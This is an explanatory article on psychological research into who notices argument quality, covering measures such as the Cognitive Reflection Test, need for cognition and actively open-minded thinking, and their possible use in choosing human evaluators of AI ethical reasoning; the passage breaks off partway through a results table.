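# Individual differences in sensitivity to argument quality, and their use in choosing people to judge AI ethical reasoning

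## Argument quality, sensitivity to it, and the four traits

Sensitivity to argument quality is the degree to which a person accepts strong arguments more readily than weak ones, or rates them higher. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, mostly by giving people arguments whose quality the researchers had set in advance and checking who noticed the difference. Some people notice much more than others, and four traits that take minutes to measure may help predict who will. They are cognitive reflection (the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer), need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), actively open-minded thinking or AOT (willingness to consider other views and to revise one's own in light of evidence) and numeracy (skill with numbers such as proportions and probabilities).

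The traits might help in choosing people to judge AI moral reasoning. AI systems now write moral arguments, for example when they advise a user on whether to report a colleague or defend a verdict on euthanasia. People are often asked to judge how good this reasoning is, but there is no answer key to check their judgments against, as there is in arithmetic. When two careful evaluators disagree, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which of them to trust. An organisation may still be able to choose its evaluators, either by admitting only people who score above a cut-off on some test (screening) or by admitting everyone and counting some people's judgments more (weighting).

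The studies behind trait tests have used quite different standards for what counts as a strong argument. Whether a test is suitable for choosing people to judge AI ethical reasoning depends on which standard its studies used.

### What counts as a strong argument

Logical validity is the clearest standard of argument quality. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. "Whatever causes pain is wrong; vaccination causes pain; so vaccination is wrong" is valid but plainly unsound. A study that relies on validity can mark answers right or wrong, because logicians agree on whether a syllogism is valid, but it tests only the step from premises to conclusion. In ethics, the problem is rarely in that step. Almost any moral argument becomes valid once its missing general premise is added, such as "whatever is unnatural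 is wrong". Readers must then decide whether to accept that premise, which logic cannot settle.

Textbook fallacies come closer to how people argue. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) gave 1,325 Finns fifty fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. The fallacies were of five types: attacks on the person, appeals to nature, appeals to ignorance, circular reasoning and slippery slopes. One item was the argument that the world should not use more nuclear power because splitting atomic nuclei by force is unnatural.

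This standard is weak because hardly any form of argument is bad in every case. Marin and colleagues themselves point out that an appeal to authority can be justified or not, depending on the authority and the situation. Another example is an item that their study counts as a fallacy, which recommends legalising cannabis on the ground that many abusers of harder drugs would switch to it. The item gives no support for this prediction, but a participant who believes that evidence for such switching exists could give it a middling rating without having reasoned badly. Schooling may also raise people's scores on a fallacy key. About a third of the Finnish sample reported knowing quite a lot or more about argumentation, a level that the researchers illustrated with university courses on the subject.

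Other researchers rely on experts to rate each argument or to choose the arguments in the first place. Marin and colleagues did this in part, with a philosopher who specialises in argumentation advising on their topics and items. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen fixed the strength of each argument by established criteria of sound argumentation and compared it with the personal beliefs of their 249 participants. Expert standards can cover relevance, missing evidence and much else that validity does not cover. The drawback is that experts share a training, and perhaps a moral outlook. A layperson who disagrees with a panel of philosophers about an argument over euthanasia may be missing a flaw, or may hold a premise that few philosophers accept.

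Persuasion researchers have mostly used pretested persuasiveness to measure argument quality. They write a large pool of arguments for a proposal and show them to a separate sample. Arguments that prompt mainly favourable thoughts are called "strong", and those that prompt mainly objections are called "weak". The method is easy to use and works for any topic, but it has no standard of good reasoning. It records only what an earlier group found convincing, so a bad argument counts as strong if that group liked it. This is the most worrying of the four gaps for evaluating AI systems, because an evaluator is supposed to catch arguments that convince people but shouldn't.

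So a person can score well against one answer key and poorly against another, and a trait that predicts agreement with pretest ratings does not necessarily predict how well someone detects invalid syllogisms.

### Sensitivity and leniency

Even after a study has settled on a key, the share of strong arguments that a person accepts is useless as a score on its own, because someone who accepts everything gets 100%. Signal detection theory provides a way to remove leniency, a general readiness to accept arguments whatever their quality, from the score. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory to describe how observers detect faint signals in noise, and it also applies fairly well to arguments.

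The model runs as follows. Each argument leaves the rater with an impression of strength, which one can picture as a point on a line. Impressions of weak arguments scatter in a bell curve around one average, and impressions of strong arguments scatter in an equally wide bell curve around a higher average. The rater accepts an argument whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Leniency, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Let H be the share of strong arguments that the rater accepts and F the share of weak ones, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

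H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the line. Applying it to both equations, and then subtracting one from the other or adding them, gives the two working formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the rater does not discriminate at all. A negative c means the rater has a low threshold and is therefore lenient, while a positive c means the rater is strict.

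If one rater accepts 80% of the strong arguments and 30% of the weak ones, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16, since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524. If a second rater accepts 95% of the strong arguments and 65% of the weak ones, d′ is 1.26 and c is −1.02, since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.65) is 0.385. By the model, the two differ mostly in leniency, even though the raw gap between strong and weak is 50 percentage points for the first and only 30 for the second. If the second rater adopted the first's threshold and kept the same d′, she would accept about 78% of the strong arguments and 32% of the weak ones, almost the same as the first rater. Choosing judges by the raw gap would therefore exclude her mostly for leniency, which clearer instructions might well correct.

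If a rater accepts every strong argument, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add half an acceptance to each count and one argument to each total. The estimates are also noisy. With twenty strong and twenty weak arguments, the standard error of d′ for these two raters is roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference of 0.11 between them would be too small to detect, while the difference in c would probably be detectable. When participants give ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers more often compare each person's average ratings of strong and weak arguments, which serves the same purpose but has some of the same problems as raw gaps.

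This helps only if the study contains both strong and weak arguments. Marin and colleagues included twenty strong arguments, but only as fillers; their main scores are average ratings of the fallacies, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). A low average can mean that someone is good at spotting fallacies or that they rate all arguments harshly. If people high in some trait just give lower ratings overall, the trait will look like skill at spotting fallacies.

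### How researchers measure the traits

Performance tests with right and wrong answers measure two of the four traits, and self-reports measure the other two. This difference matters a lot when choosing judges.

The standard measure of cognitive reflection is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. It has three short problems, and the score is the number answered correctly. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The other two problems also have tempting wrong answers (100 minutes instead of 5 minutes, and 24 days instead of 47 days).

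Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes to mind first and that good scorers suppress it. People who answered correctly had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but people who answered 10 cents had never crossed out the correct answer. Those who got the problem wrong also thought it was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%. And respondents did far better on a problem that requires the same kind of arithmetic but suggests no quick answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents.

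Across 35 studies and 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, the average score was 1.24. A third got nothing right and 17% got everything right. Averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test has only four possible scores, so it separates individuals only coarsely. Partly for that reason, and partly because many people in online panels have seen the original items before, researchers have since written longer and non-numerical versions. Men scored higher than women in Frederick's data (1.47 against 1.03), and two thirds of the people with perfect scores were men, so a strict cut-off on the original test would favour men in choosing a panel.

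The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty described need for cognition in 1982 as a tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking. The usual scale is an 18-item version from 1984. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me", or how well the statements describe them. The researcher reverses the scores on negative items, such as "thinking is not my idea of fun", and then adds up all the scores. The scale relies entirely on self-report, so a person who loves thinking but does it badly can get the top score.

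The psychologist Jonathan Baron originated the concept of AOT. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews the 25 years that their group spent turning it into a questionnaire. Their first version, from 1997, mixed new items with items from existing scales of dogmatism and openness. The questionnaire had 41 items by 2007, and the researchers later cut it to 30 by dropping items that measured other concepts or built political views into the score. The version they now recommend has 13 items. Respondents rate each on a six-point scale from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (6), with no neutral point, and items such as "changing your mind is a sign of weakness" are scored in reverse. Most of the rewording of items concerned the word "belief", which religious respondents may read as their faith and which inflated the link between low AOT and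 religiosity.

A scale's length and wording affect its reliability, meaning the consistency of its items with one another. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the reliability of the 13-item scale at .84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten AOT items that Marin and colleagues used had a reliability of .66. Low reliability shrinks observed correlations. Under the standard model of test scores, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Even if argument evaluation were measured perfectly, a true correlation of .40 would appear as .37 with the 13-item scale and .32 with the ten items. Differences in reliability may therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies of AOT.

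A more basic worry is that AOT questionnaires measure people's attitude towards good thinking, which they may not live up to. Respondents can also easily see which answer is wanted, for example that they should disagree that changing one's mind is weak. Volunteers in a psychology study have little reason to pretend, but applicants for paid evaluation work do. Applicants can't fake a correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, though they can look it up.

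Numeracy tests, finally, grew largely out of medical research, where it mattered whether patients could understand statements of risk. They consist of short problems, and the score is the number correct. In a typical item, test-takers estimate how many of 1,000 rolls of a fair die will come up even (500). The main difference from the CRT is that the problems have no tempting wrong answer. It is not obvious how numeracy would help with moral arguments, except those that rest on figures, as arguments about vaccination, punishment or the allocation of medical care often do.

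### How the traits relate to one another and to intelligence

A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation they have in common. Frederick found a correlation of .22 between the CRT and need for cognition among 944 people, so the two share under 5% of their variation. If both scores follow bell curves, about 57% of the people in the top half on the CRT would also be in the top half on need for cognition, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The CRT correlated more strongly with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general ability that employers use (.43), and with the SAT, the American college entrance exam (.44). Need for cognition and the Wonderlic correlated at only .19.

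The Comprehensive Thinking Styles Questionnaire was developed to find out whether these are several traits or one trait that the tests measure with varying success. Its developers took 265 items from fifteen existing scales, kept those that correlated at least .21 with the CRT, and reduced them over several rounds to 24. The answers fell into four groups: AOT, close-minded thinking (a view of truth as black and white), preference for intuition, and preference for effort, whose items all come from the need for cognition scale. A statistical model with four related factors fitted the answers far better than a model with one. AOT and preference for effort correlated at .33, so they are related, but far too weakly to use one in place of the other. Because every item had to correlate with the CRT, the selection rule builds in some resemblance, and the true range of thinking styles is probably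 wider than the questionnaire suggests.

Correlations across a whole sample can hide the different ways people combine the traits. In *Types of Analytic Thinkers*, Svedholm-Häkkinen (2025) used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of scores, on three samples of 339, 400 and 2,484 people. The analysis found five profiles, two of them non-analytic. Of the other three, "Overall Analytic" thinkers scored high on AOT, need for cognition and the CRT. "Open" thinkers scored high on AOT and need for cognition but not on the CRT, and "Reflective" thinkers showed the opposite pattern.

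Reflective thinkers are the difficult group for anyone choosing judges. Overall Analytic and Open thinkers had the outcomes expected of analytic people on measures such as susceptibility to misinformation and conspiracy mentality, but Reflective thinkers did not. A cut-off on the CRT alone would tend to admit Reflective thinkers and exclude Open ones. These results are limited evidence about who would judge well, because resisting misinformation is a different task from judging a moral argument. But they count against the practice of averaging the three measures into one "analytic thinking" score, which Svedholm-Häkkinen warns against for the same reason.

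The CRT may just be a short intelligence test that includes some mathematics. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2021), a set of meta-analyses that pooled up to 44 samples and 20,307 people for each relationship examined. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection, and there was no sign of a separate reflection factor. The results were similar for verbal versions of the test, which suggests that removing the numbers does not solve the problem.

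*The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues, to the contrary, that the CRT measures miserly processing, the tendency to settle for the first answer that comes easily to mind, and that neither intelligence tests nor measures of executive functioning assess this tendency in the same way. Stanovich and Toplak reason that an ordinary intelligence item contains no tempting wrong answer, so it shows what people can do when a problem plainly calls for effort but gives little indication of whether they will make that effort unprompted. Both positions can be partly right, because intelligence can account for most of the variation in a test's scores while the rest still predicts something that intelligence doesn't.

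In practice, a trait's value depends on its unique prediction, which is how much it improves a forecast that already includes the other measures. AOT does well by this standard. Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item scale correlated with all 20 subtests of a broad battery of rational thinking and improved prediction beyond cognitive ability for 17 of them. Other research adds further controls. *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning*, for example, controlled for numeracy as well as cognitive ability when it compared AOT with cognitive reflection on a ratio-bias task, in which 9 winning tickets in 100 can look better than 1 in 10. Without such controls, a correlation between the CRT and good judgment of arguments could simply mean that clever people judge arguments better, in which case an organisation could use any decent ability test.

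Even a unique prediction may not hold for every person or topic. An interaction occurs when the relationship between two variables depends on a third. If cognitive reflection correlated with sensitivity to arguments about tuition fees but not to arguments about abortion, reflection and topic would interact, and a single correlation averaged over both topics would hide the difference. AOT provides a real but uncertain example. In one study that Stanovich and Toplak review, liberals and conservatives high in AOT disagreed more about climate change than those low in it, the opposite of what one would expect from open-mindedness. A later study found no such interaction.

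## Persuasion experiments with people high and low in need for cognition

Most persuasion research on need for cognition tests for an interaction between the trait and argument quality. Researchers write two messages in favour of the same proposal, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments. Each participant reads one of them, chosen at random, and then reports their attitude towards the proposal. Because assignment is random, if people who read the strong message are clearly more favourable, the difference in arguments is the likely cause. The researchers then check whether this gap is larger among people who score high in need for cognition.

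Suppose high scorers average 7 on a nine-point attitude scale after the strong message and 4 after the weak one, while low scorers average 6 and 5. The gaps are 3 and 1, so the interaction is 2 points. Comparing gaps removes the effect of leniency fairly well, because if high scorers were a point harsher about everything, their averages would be 6 and 3 and the gap would still be 3.

This design has two limitations for choosing judges. Each reader sees only strong or only weak arguments, so the experiment measures sensitivity to argument quality for groups, not individuals. Researchers also cannot randomly assign need for cognition, so high scorers may show a larger difference in response to strong and weak arguments because they read better or know more about the topic.

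### The model and the exam experiment

Petty and Cacioppo expected high scorers to show the larger gap because of their elaboration likelihood model, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration is careful thought about the information that bears on an issue. How much a reader elaborates depends on motivation and ability. Personal relevance and need for cognition raise motivation, while knowledge of the topic raises ability and distraction lowers it. Readers who elaborate a lot are persuaded, if at all, by the merits they see in the arguments, while those who elaborate little rely more on cues such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. Elaboration varies along a continuum, so the model predicts a smaller gap for low scorers, but not necessarily no gap.

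Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested the prediction in 1983 with a proposal for a comprehensive exam. Petty and Cacioppo's arguments on this topic are for a "senior comprehensive exam" that students would have to pass in their major to graduate. Nine of the arguments are strong and nine are weak. One strong argument is that grade averages at Duke University rose by 31% in a five-year study after the university introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. Another is that graduates would get higher starting salaries. The benefits given in the weak arguments include more anxiety among students and more support from parents.

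As predicted, students high in need for cognition were more positive about the exam if the arguments were strong than if they were weak, and students low in the trait were less sensitive to the difference, according to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary of the experiment. Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986) also found, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, that people high in the trait were more likely to think about the message. This supports the model's account of why the trait matters, but it doesn't show whether the extra thinking was any good.

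Carpenter tested the model's prediction more broadly in a 2015 meta-analysis of argument quality and processing type. In this model, processing type depends on anything that affects how much readers think about a message, including distraction, personal relevance and prior knowledge as well as need for cognition. Averaging across all these factors tests the model, but the average could be substantial even if need for cognition had no effect. An organisation that wants to select people by need for cognition needs an estimate from the studies that measured it.

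### The circularity objection

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe has raised the most serious objection to these experiments. Petty and Cacioppo defined strong and weak messages by pretesting them on readers they had told to think carefully. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, calls this indefensible as a treatment of argument quality because it uses no independent standard. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, similarly complains that researchers have generally treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool".

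The definition makes part of the theory hard to disprove. If careful readers in a new experiment responded equally to both messages, the researchers could always conclude that the messages had not differed in strength or that the readers had not been careful. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), a study with students at the University of Nijmegen, quotes O'Keefe, who wrote in an earlier book that saying strong arguments persuade careful readers better is like saying "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

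But the objection applies to only part of the result. By definition, strong arguments do better with people who think carefully about them. The experiments also found that people who say they enjoy thinking behave like those careful readers without being told to, and that low scorers show a smaller gap between strong and weak arguments. The definition doesn't guarantee either finding. Taken alone, these findings show that high scorers agree with the pretest readers more than low scorers do. They don't show whether the pretest readers were right.

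O'Keefe himself thinks they were probably right, at least about the exam. He grants that the strong messages make better arguments, for example because their evidence is more relevant and their sources have less to gain. The Nijmegen study checked this with a method that did not depend on persuasion. Two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, analysed all eighteen arguments and asked a set of critical questions suited to each type of reasoning. If an argument explained a rise in grades by harder work, they asked whether another explanation was plausible. About 90% of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. There were only two judges, and 71% is high for supposedly weak arguments, but the difference is large enough that the pretest labels were probably not arbitrary.

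It is less clear which flaws readers respond to. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguish the likelihood that the exam would have the claimed consequence (which they call argument strength) from the desirability of that consequence (argument valence). The original messages mix the two. "The exam will raise salaries" could be a poor argument because the evidence is bad, even though everyone wants a higher salary. When Areni and Lutz had participants rate the original arguments on both, the strong and weak sets differed only in desirability. The judges in the Nijmegen study, however, found more flaws of both kinds in the weak set, so the participants had apparently missed the problems with the evidence.

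The Nijmegen researchers then ran an experiment in which only likelihood varied. Sixty students read about a planned oral exam for graduates, with three advantages that were the same in every version. In the weak version, the researchers damaged the support for each advantage:

- The text claimed that grades had risen by 34% after the exam's introduction, but added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
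- A teacher vouched for the improvement in teaching, where the strong version cited the education ministry.
- The evidence for higher starting salaries at universities came from one hotel and catering school, where the strong version cited two universities.

Half of the students read that the exam would start at their own university the next year, which should have made them careful. The quality of the arguments still had no detectable effect on their attitudes. With 15 readers in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation, so this null result is weak evidence. The thoughts that the students listed after reading are stronger evidence, because only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the planted flaws.

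The experiment did not measure need for cognition, so high scorers might have done better, but it shows how the exam result could mislead. If high scorers in 1983 were mainly quicker to notice that anxiety is undesirable, they were sensitive to argument quality only in a narrow sense and might still have overlooked the tutorials. O'Keefe suggests that even people who think hard are probably sensitive to some flaws and not others, and he cites evidence that careful readers still give a single example too much weight. An evaluator who checks only whether the promised outcome is desirable will pass the many bad moral arguments that promise something everybody wants on evidence that doesn't support it.

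### Attitudes and judgments of quality

Even with a perfect set of strong and weak arguments, these experiments would measure whether people favour the exam, not whether they think the arguments for it are good. Without misjudging any argument, one student might accept that the Duke figures are impressive but oppose the exam because she has a job and no time to revise, and another might find the case for the exam weak but support it for his own reasons. Some of the Nijmegen students who would have had to sit the exam rated it as sensible and good but also as unwanted and unpleasant, and the attitude score averaged the four ratings.

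Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, but they do not claim that attitudes measure accuracy. They follow the psychologist Leon Festinger in holding that attitudes cannot be correct "in any absolute sense", and they suspect that people see an attitude as correct to the extent that it seems good for their own well-being. That criterion makes sense in a theory of persuasion, but it is the wrong one for someone judging whether an argument for euthanasia works, whatever they think of euthanasia.

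People who think more about a message do not always judge it more fairly, either. In the model, elaboration can be relatively objective, guided mainly by the arguments, or it can be biased by the reader's initial attitude. A person who enjoys thinking and already dislikes a conclusion may use the extra effort to find objections. The exam was a convenient topic because few students are likely to have had firm views about it beforehand. Later researchers have used the same design with moral topics, where prior convictions are more likely, in one case with strong and weak arguments about incest.

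A small gap in attitudes is also not always a sign of poor thinking. O'Keefe argues that it is often reasonable to rely on a credible source, because nobody has time to examine every argument, and that a low scorer who does so may end up with sensible opinions. This reasoning doesn't apply to evaluators, whose job is to examine the argument. Evaluators of written reasoning would also need to avoid being swayed by length. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn from experience that longer messages tend to be stronger, and then find a message more persuasive just because it is long.

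### Whether the trait stands in for ability

In the model, need for cognition is a matter of motivation, not ability, but the exam design can't separate the two. Differences in ability can produce a similar pattern. Wood and colleagues, for example, found that argument quality mattered for readers who had relevant knowledge in memory. If people high in need for cognition also tend to know more or read better, a researcher who measures only the trait will attribute to it effects that are partly due to ability.

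*Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (2016) is a rare case in which researchers measured both need for cognition and verbal ability. Thirty-two students at the University of Toronto Mississauga read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and as many for and against genetic engineering in food production. They read the favourable arguments first for one topic and the unfavourable ones first for the other. They rated their attitudes before and after reading, filled in the 18-item need for cognition scale, and took vocabulary and reading comprehension tests, whose scores the researchers combined into one measure of verbal ability.

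Students with low verbal ability moved towards whichever side they had read last, while those with high verbal ability ended up with similar attitudes in either order. This interaction between verbal ability and order remained after the researchers controlled for need for cognition (p = .013), which did not itself interact with order. Verbal ability also predicted how much of the arguments students remembered, but need for cognition did not. Poor measurement of need for cognition is not an obvious explanation, because its scale had a reliability of .89, compared with .60 and .67 for the two verbal tests.

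Earlier research had found that need for cognition does affect the influence of order. In a mock-jury study from 1990, for example, people high in the trait followed whichever side had interpreted an ambiguous confession first, while people low in it relied more on the later interpretation. The usual explanation is that high scorers form an opinion early and then discount what follows. If so, people who enjoy thinking are less likely to favour what they read last but more likely to favour what they read first. That would be a drawback in an evaluator who reads two AI answers in sequence, and it is a reason to vary the order whoever the evaluators are.

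The Toronto study is too small to overturn this earlier work. As the researchers acknowledge, an interaction may still exist even though they did not find one among 32 people. They did not test whether the effect of verbal ability was reliably larger than that of need for cognition, nor did they vary the quality of the arguments. Resisting the influence of order is useful for a judge, but someone who can do so could still accept weak arguments from both sides equally.

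The study is more useful for the correlation of .39 it found between the two measures. This is about twice the .19 that Frederick found between need for cognition and a short test of general ability, although the study had only 32 people and the 95% confidence interval runs from about .05 to .65. A correlation of .39 would be too weak for need for cognition to substitute for a reading test, but strong enough that some of the trait's apparent effect could come from verbal ability. The exam experiments would need to include both measures to show how much. When people rate arguments directly, need for cognition can lose its unique effect once the analysis includes other traits, which is consistent with verbal ability explaining part of the effect.

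An encyclopedia entry on the trait, *Need for Cognition*, notes that people low in need for cognition can think as carefully as people high in it when a situation strongly calls for careful thought. Paid evaluators with clear instructions are probably in such a situation. If the trait works mainly through motivation, much of the difference between high and low scorers could disappear once evaluation is their job, and selecting for the trait would help little. If the trait partly reflects verbal ability, some of the difference would remain, but a reading comprehension test would measure that ability more directly and be harder to fake than a questionnaire.

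## Studies in which people rate the quality of arguments

Researchers can ask people to rate how good an argument is, regardless of whether they agree with its conclusion, and compare the ratings with an answer key. They then do not have to infer judgments of quality from attitudes. If everyone rates many arguments, researchers can also score each person, which was not possible in the exam experiments.

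### The Argument Evaluation Test

Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the Argument Evaluation Test (AET) in 1997. Participants read fictional dialogues about political and social issues and rate how strong a counterargument is, given the argument that came before it. Standardised tests of argumentation skill are still rare, according to *Measuring university students’ ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*.

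In an invented dialogue of this type, one speaker says the voting age should fall to 16 because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax. A strong reply might be that hardly any of them earn enough to pay tax. A weak reply might be that teenagers spend too much time on their phones, which doesn't address the speaker's reason. A participant who opposes votes at 16 may be tempted to rate both replies highly.

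Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that each argument in the AET is a single sentence, and that Stanovich and West used their own intuition to decide how strong it was. Eight philosophy experts then rated the arguments, and their ratings confirmed these decisions.

The analysis separates the influence of argument quality from the influence of the participant's own opinion, using a regression for each person. Let R be the participant's rating of an argument, Q the experts' rating, and P the degree to which the participant's opinion favours the side that the argument supports. The regression finds the values of a, u and v that best fit all of that person's ratings:

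R = a + u·Q + v·P + error

The weight u is how much the person's rating rises with expert-rated quality when opinion stays the same, and v is how much it rises with opinion when quality stays the same. Rating everything harshly lowers a but not u, so the AET separates leniency from sensitivity to quality, much as d′ does.

If all the scores are in standard deviations, the weight on quality depends on three correlations:

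u = [r(R,Q) − r(R,P) × r(Q,P)] / [1 − r(Q,P)²]

Suppose that Anna's and Ben's ratings both correlate at .50 with the experts' ratings and at .40 with their own opinions. The strong arguments in the test tend to go against Anna's opinions (a correlation of −.20) and to support Ben's (.20). Anna's u is then .60 and Ben's is .44. Ben's is lower because he would agree with the experts to some extent even if he rated arguments only by his opinions. Anna also has the higher weight on opinion (.52 against .31), so a person can rely heavily on both quality and opinion. Whether the traits reduce reliance on opinion is therefore a separate question from whether they increase reliance on quality.

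These individual scores are noisy. If Anna and Ben had each rated twenty dialogues, each u would have a standard error of nearly .2, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. This much noise is tolerable in a study that correlates u with a trait across hundreds of people, but it is a problem when choosing Anna over Ben.

The regression also partly addresses the worry that the experts share a moral outlook. A participant who rates arguments purely by opinion gets a u of zero, even if those opinions match the experts'. But the regression removes only the opinions that the researchers measured. If a participant and the experts share an unmeasured assumption that makes an argument look good to them, that assumption still raises the participant's u.

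Deans-Browne and colleagues found that, on average, participants' prior beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did. Thompson and Evans found the same pattern in 2012. But people differed, and both AOT and cognitive ability were associated with better evaluation of the arguments. The association with AOT probably didn't just reflect cognitive ability. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman summarise the work of Stanovich's group as showing that thinking dispositions help to explain, independently of cognitive ability, who reasons rationally.

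A small effect of AOT that remains after controlling for ability would not prove much, because ability tests are imperfect. Suppose that ability correlates at .50 with u and at .40 with AOT, and that AOT has no influence of its own. AOT will then correlate at .20 with u. If the ability test has a reliability of .70, AOT will still have a weight of about .07 after controlling for ability. With enough participants, that would be statistically significant. Good evidence that AOT has its own influence therefore requires a remaining effect clearly larger than this, or the same result with several different tests of ability.

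The choice of AOT questionnaire also matters. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman analysed 2,735 Finns' answers to the long, 41-item version and found four dimensions. Some concern attitudes to knowledge, such as whether people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Others concern attitudes to people, such as whether respondents have come to hate anyone for what they stand for. The total score combines the two kinds of attitude, although a person could be intolerant of opponents but careful with evidence, or the reverse. A popular seven-item version correlated at only .60 with the full scale, so results for the long questionnaire may not hold for a short one.

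Need for cognition predicted AET scores less well than AOT did. Marin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Svedholm and Lindeman in which aspects of AOT predicted correct evaluation of counterarguments regardless of the participants' beliefs, but need for cognition did not. Cognitive ability seems to matter on other tests too. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues tested how well 225 German university students judged the plausibility of informal arguments in scientific texts and recognised fallacies in them. General cognitive ability predicted their scores, and so did a more sophisticated view of what knowledge is.

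### Telling people to think carefully

If people accept bad arguments because they don't think hard enough, telling them to think carefully should help, and would be much easier than selecting people who do so by habit. *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, 2022) tested whether this instruction helped 58 Finnish volunteers.

The researchers wrote 63 textbook fallacies and 57 reasonable arguments. One fallacy was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. One reasonable argument was that people should not drive drunk because driving requires quick reactions and alcohol slows them. Three scholars of argumentation and philosophy independently rated every item from −2 (clearly a fallacy) to +2 (a strong argument). The researchers excluded an item if any scholar found it difficult to assess or if the scholars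 disagreed about which side of the scale it belonged on. This removed 10 of the 63 fallacies and 28 of the 57 reasonable arguments. Apparently experts find it much harder to agree that a short argument is good than that it is bad, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a test with both kinds.

Each participant first judged 60 arguments as strong or weak. For the remaining 60, the researchers told 30 participants to go by their first impressions and 28 to think as reasonably and carefully as they could. From the first 60 arguments to the second, sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.13 in the first-impressions group and rose by 0.03 in the careful group. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = .46), but the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of careful thinking runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

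The instruction to be careful may have changed people's behavior too little. People who went by first impressions became about a third faster, but those in the careful group slowed down by only about 6%. The researchers point out that taking part in a reasoning study at a university may have made everyone careful from the start. Participants also made few errors under either instruction, which left little room for improvement.

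The researchers also recorded the path of the mouse, to see whether people felt drawn to the other answer before they clicked. If people have to overcome an initial attraction to a fallacy to spot it, the cursor should drift towards the wrong button before they click the right one. The cursor strayed towards the other button more before wrong answers than before correct ones. An index of how far and how long it was on the opposite side of the screen averaged .22 for errors and .12 for correct answers. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri conclude that people often have "smart intuitions" about everyday arguments, and that even those who accept a fallacy have some sense that it is weak.

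This suggests that people may not need to override a tempting wrong answer to recognise a textbook fallacy, which weakens the most obvious reason for using the CRT to choose judges. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not measure any lasting traits and the mouse paths have a simpler explanation. Harder arguments would produce both more errors and more wavering.

Many of the items also have conclusions that people could judge without looking at the reasoning, so a participant could do fairly well by accepting the believable ones and rejecting the odd ones. The fallacies include arguments that homeopathy cures flu and that vaccines are dangerous, while several of the reasonable arguments support views that almost everyone holds, such as that people should stop smoking. The AET has an advantage here because its regression takes the participant's opinions into account.

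### Which traits predict the rejection of fallacies

Marin and colleagues compared the traits most directly. They measured AOT, need for cognition and cognitive reflection in the same people, along with faith in intuition, intellectual humility and scientific reasoning. The scientific reasoning test has short problems about research, such as whether a link between larger parks and fewer endangered species shows that enlarging parks would reduce the number of endangered species. The study had no numeracy test, so it can't be used to rank numeracy against the other traits.

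The table gives the main results as standardised weights, each showing what a measure adds after adjustment for the other measures, age and familiarity with argumentation. Negative numbers mean that people who scored higher on a measure rated the fallacies as worse justified. "Own side" refers to fallacies whose conclusions the participant agreed with.

| Measure | Reliability | Correlation, all fallacies | Weight, all fallacies | Weight, own side | Weight, other side |
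|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | .55 | −.39 | −.23 | −.26 | −.08 |
| AOT | .66 | −.38 | −.22 | −.18 | −.17 |
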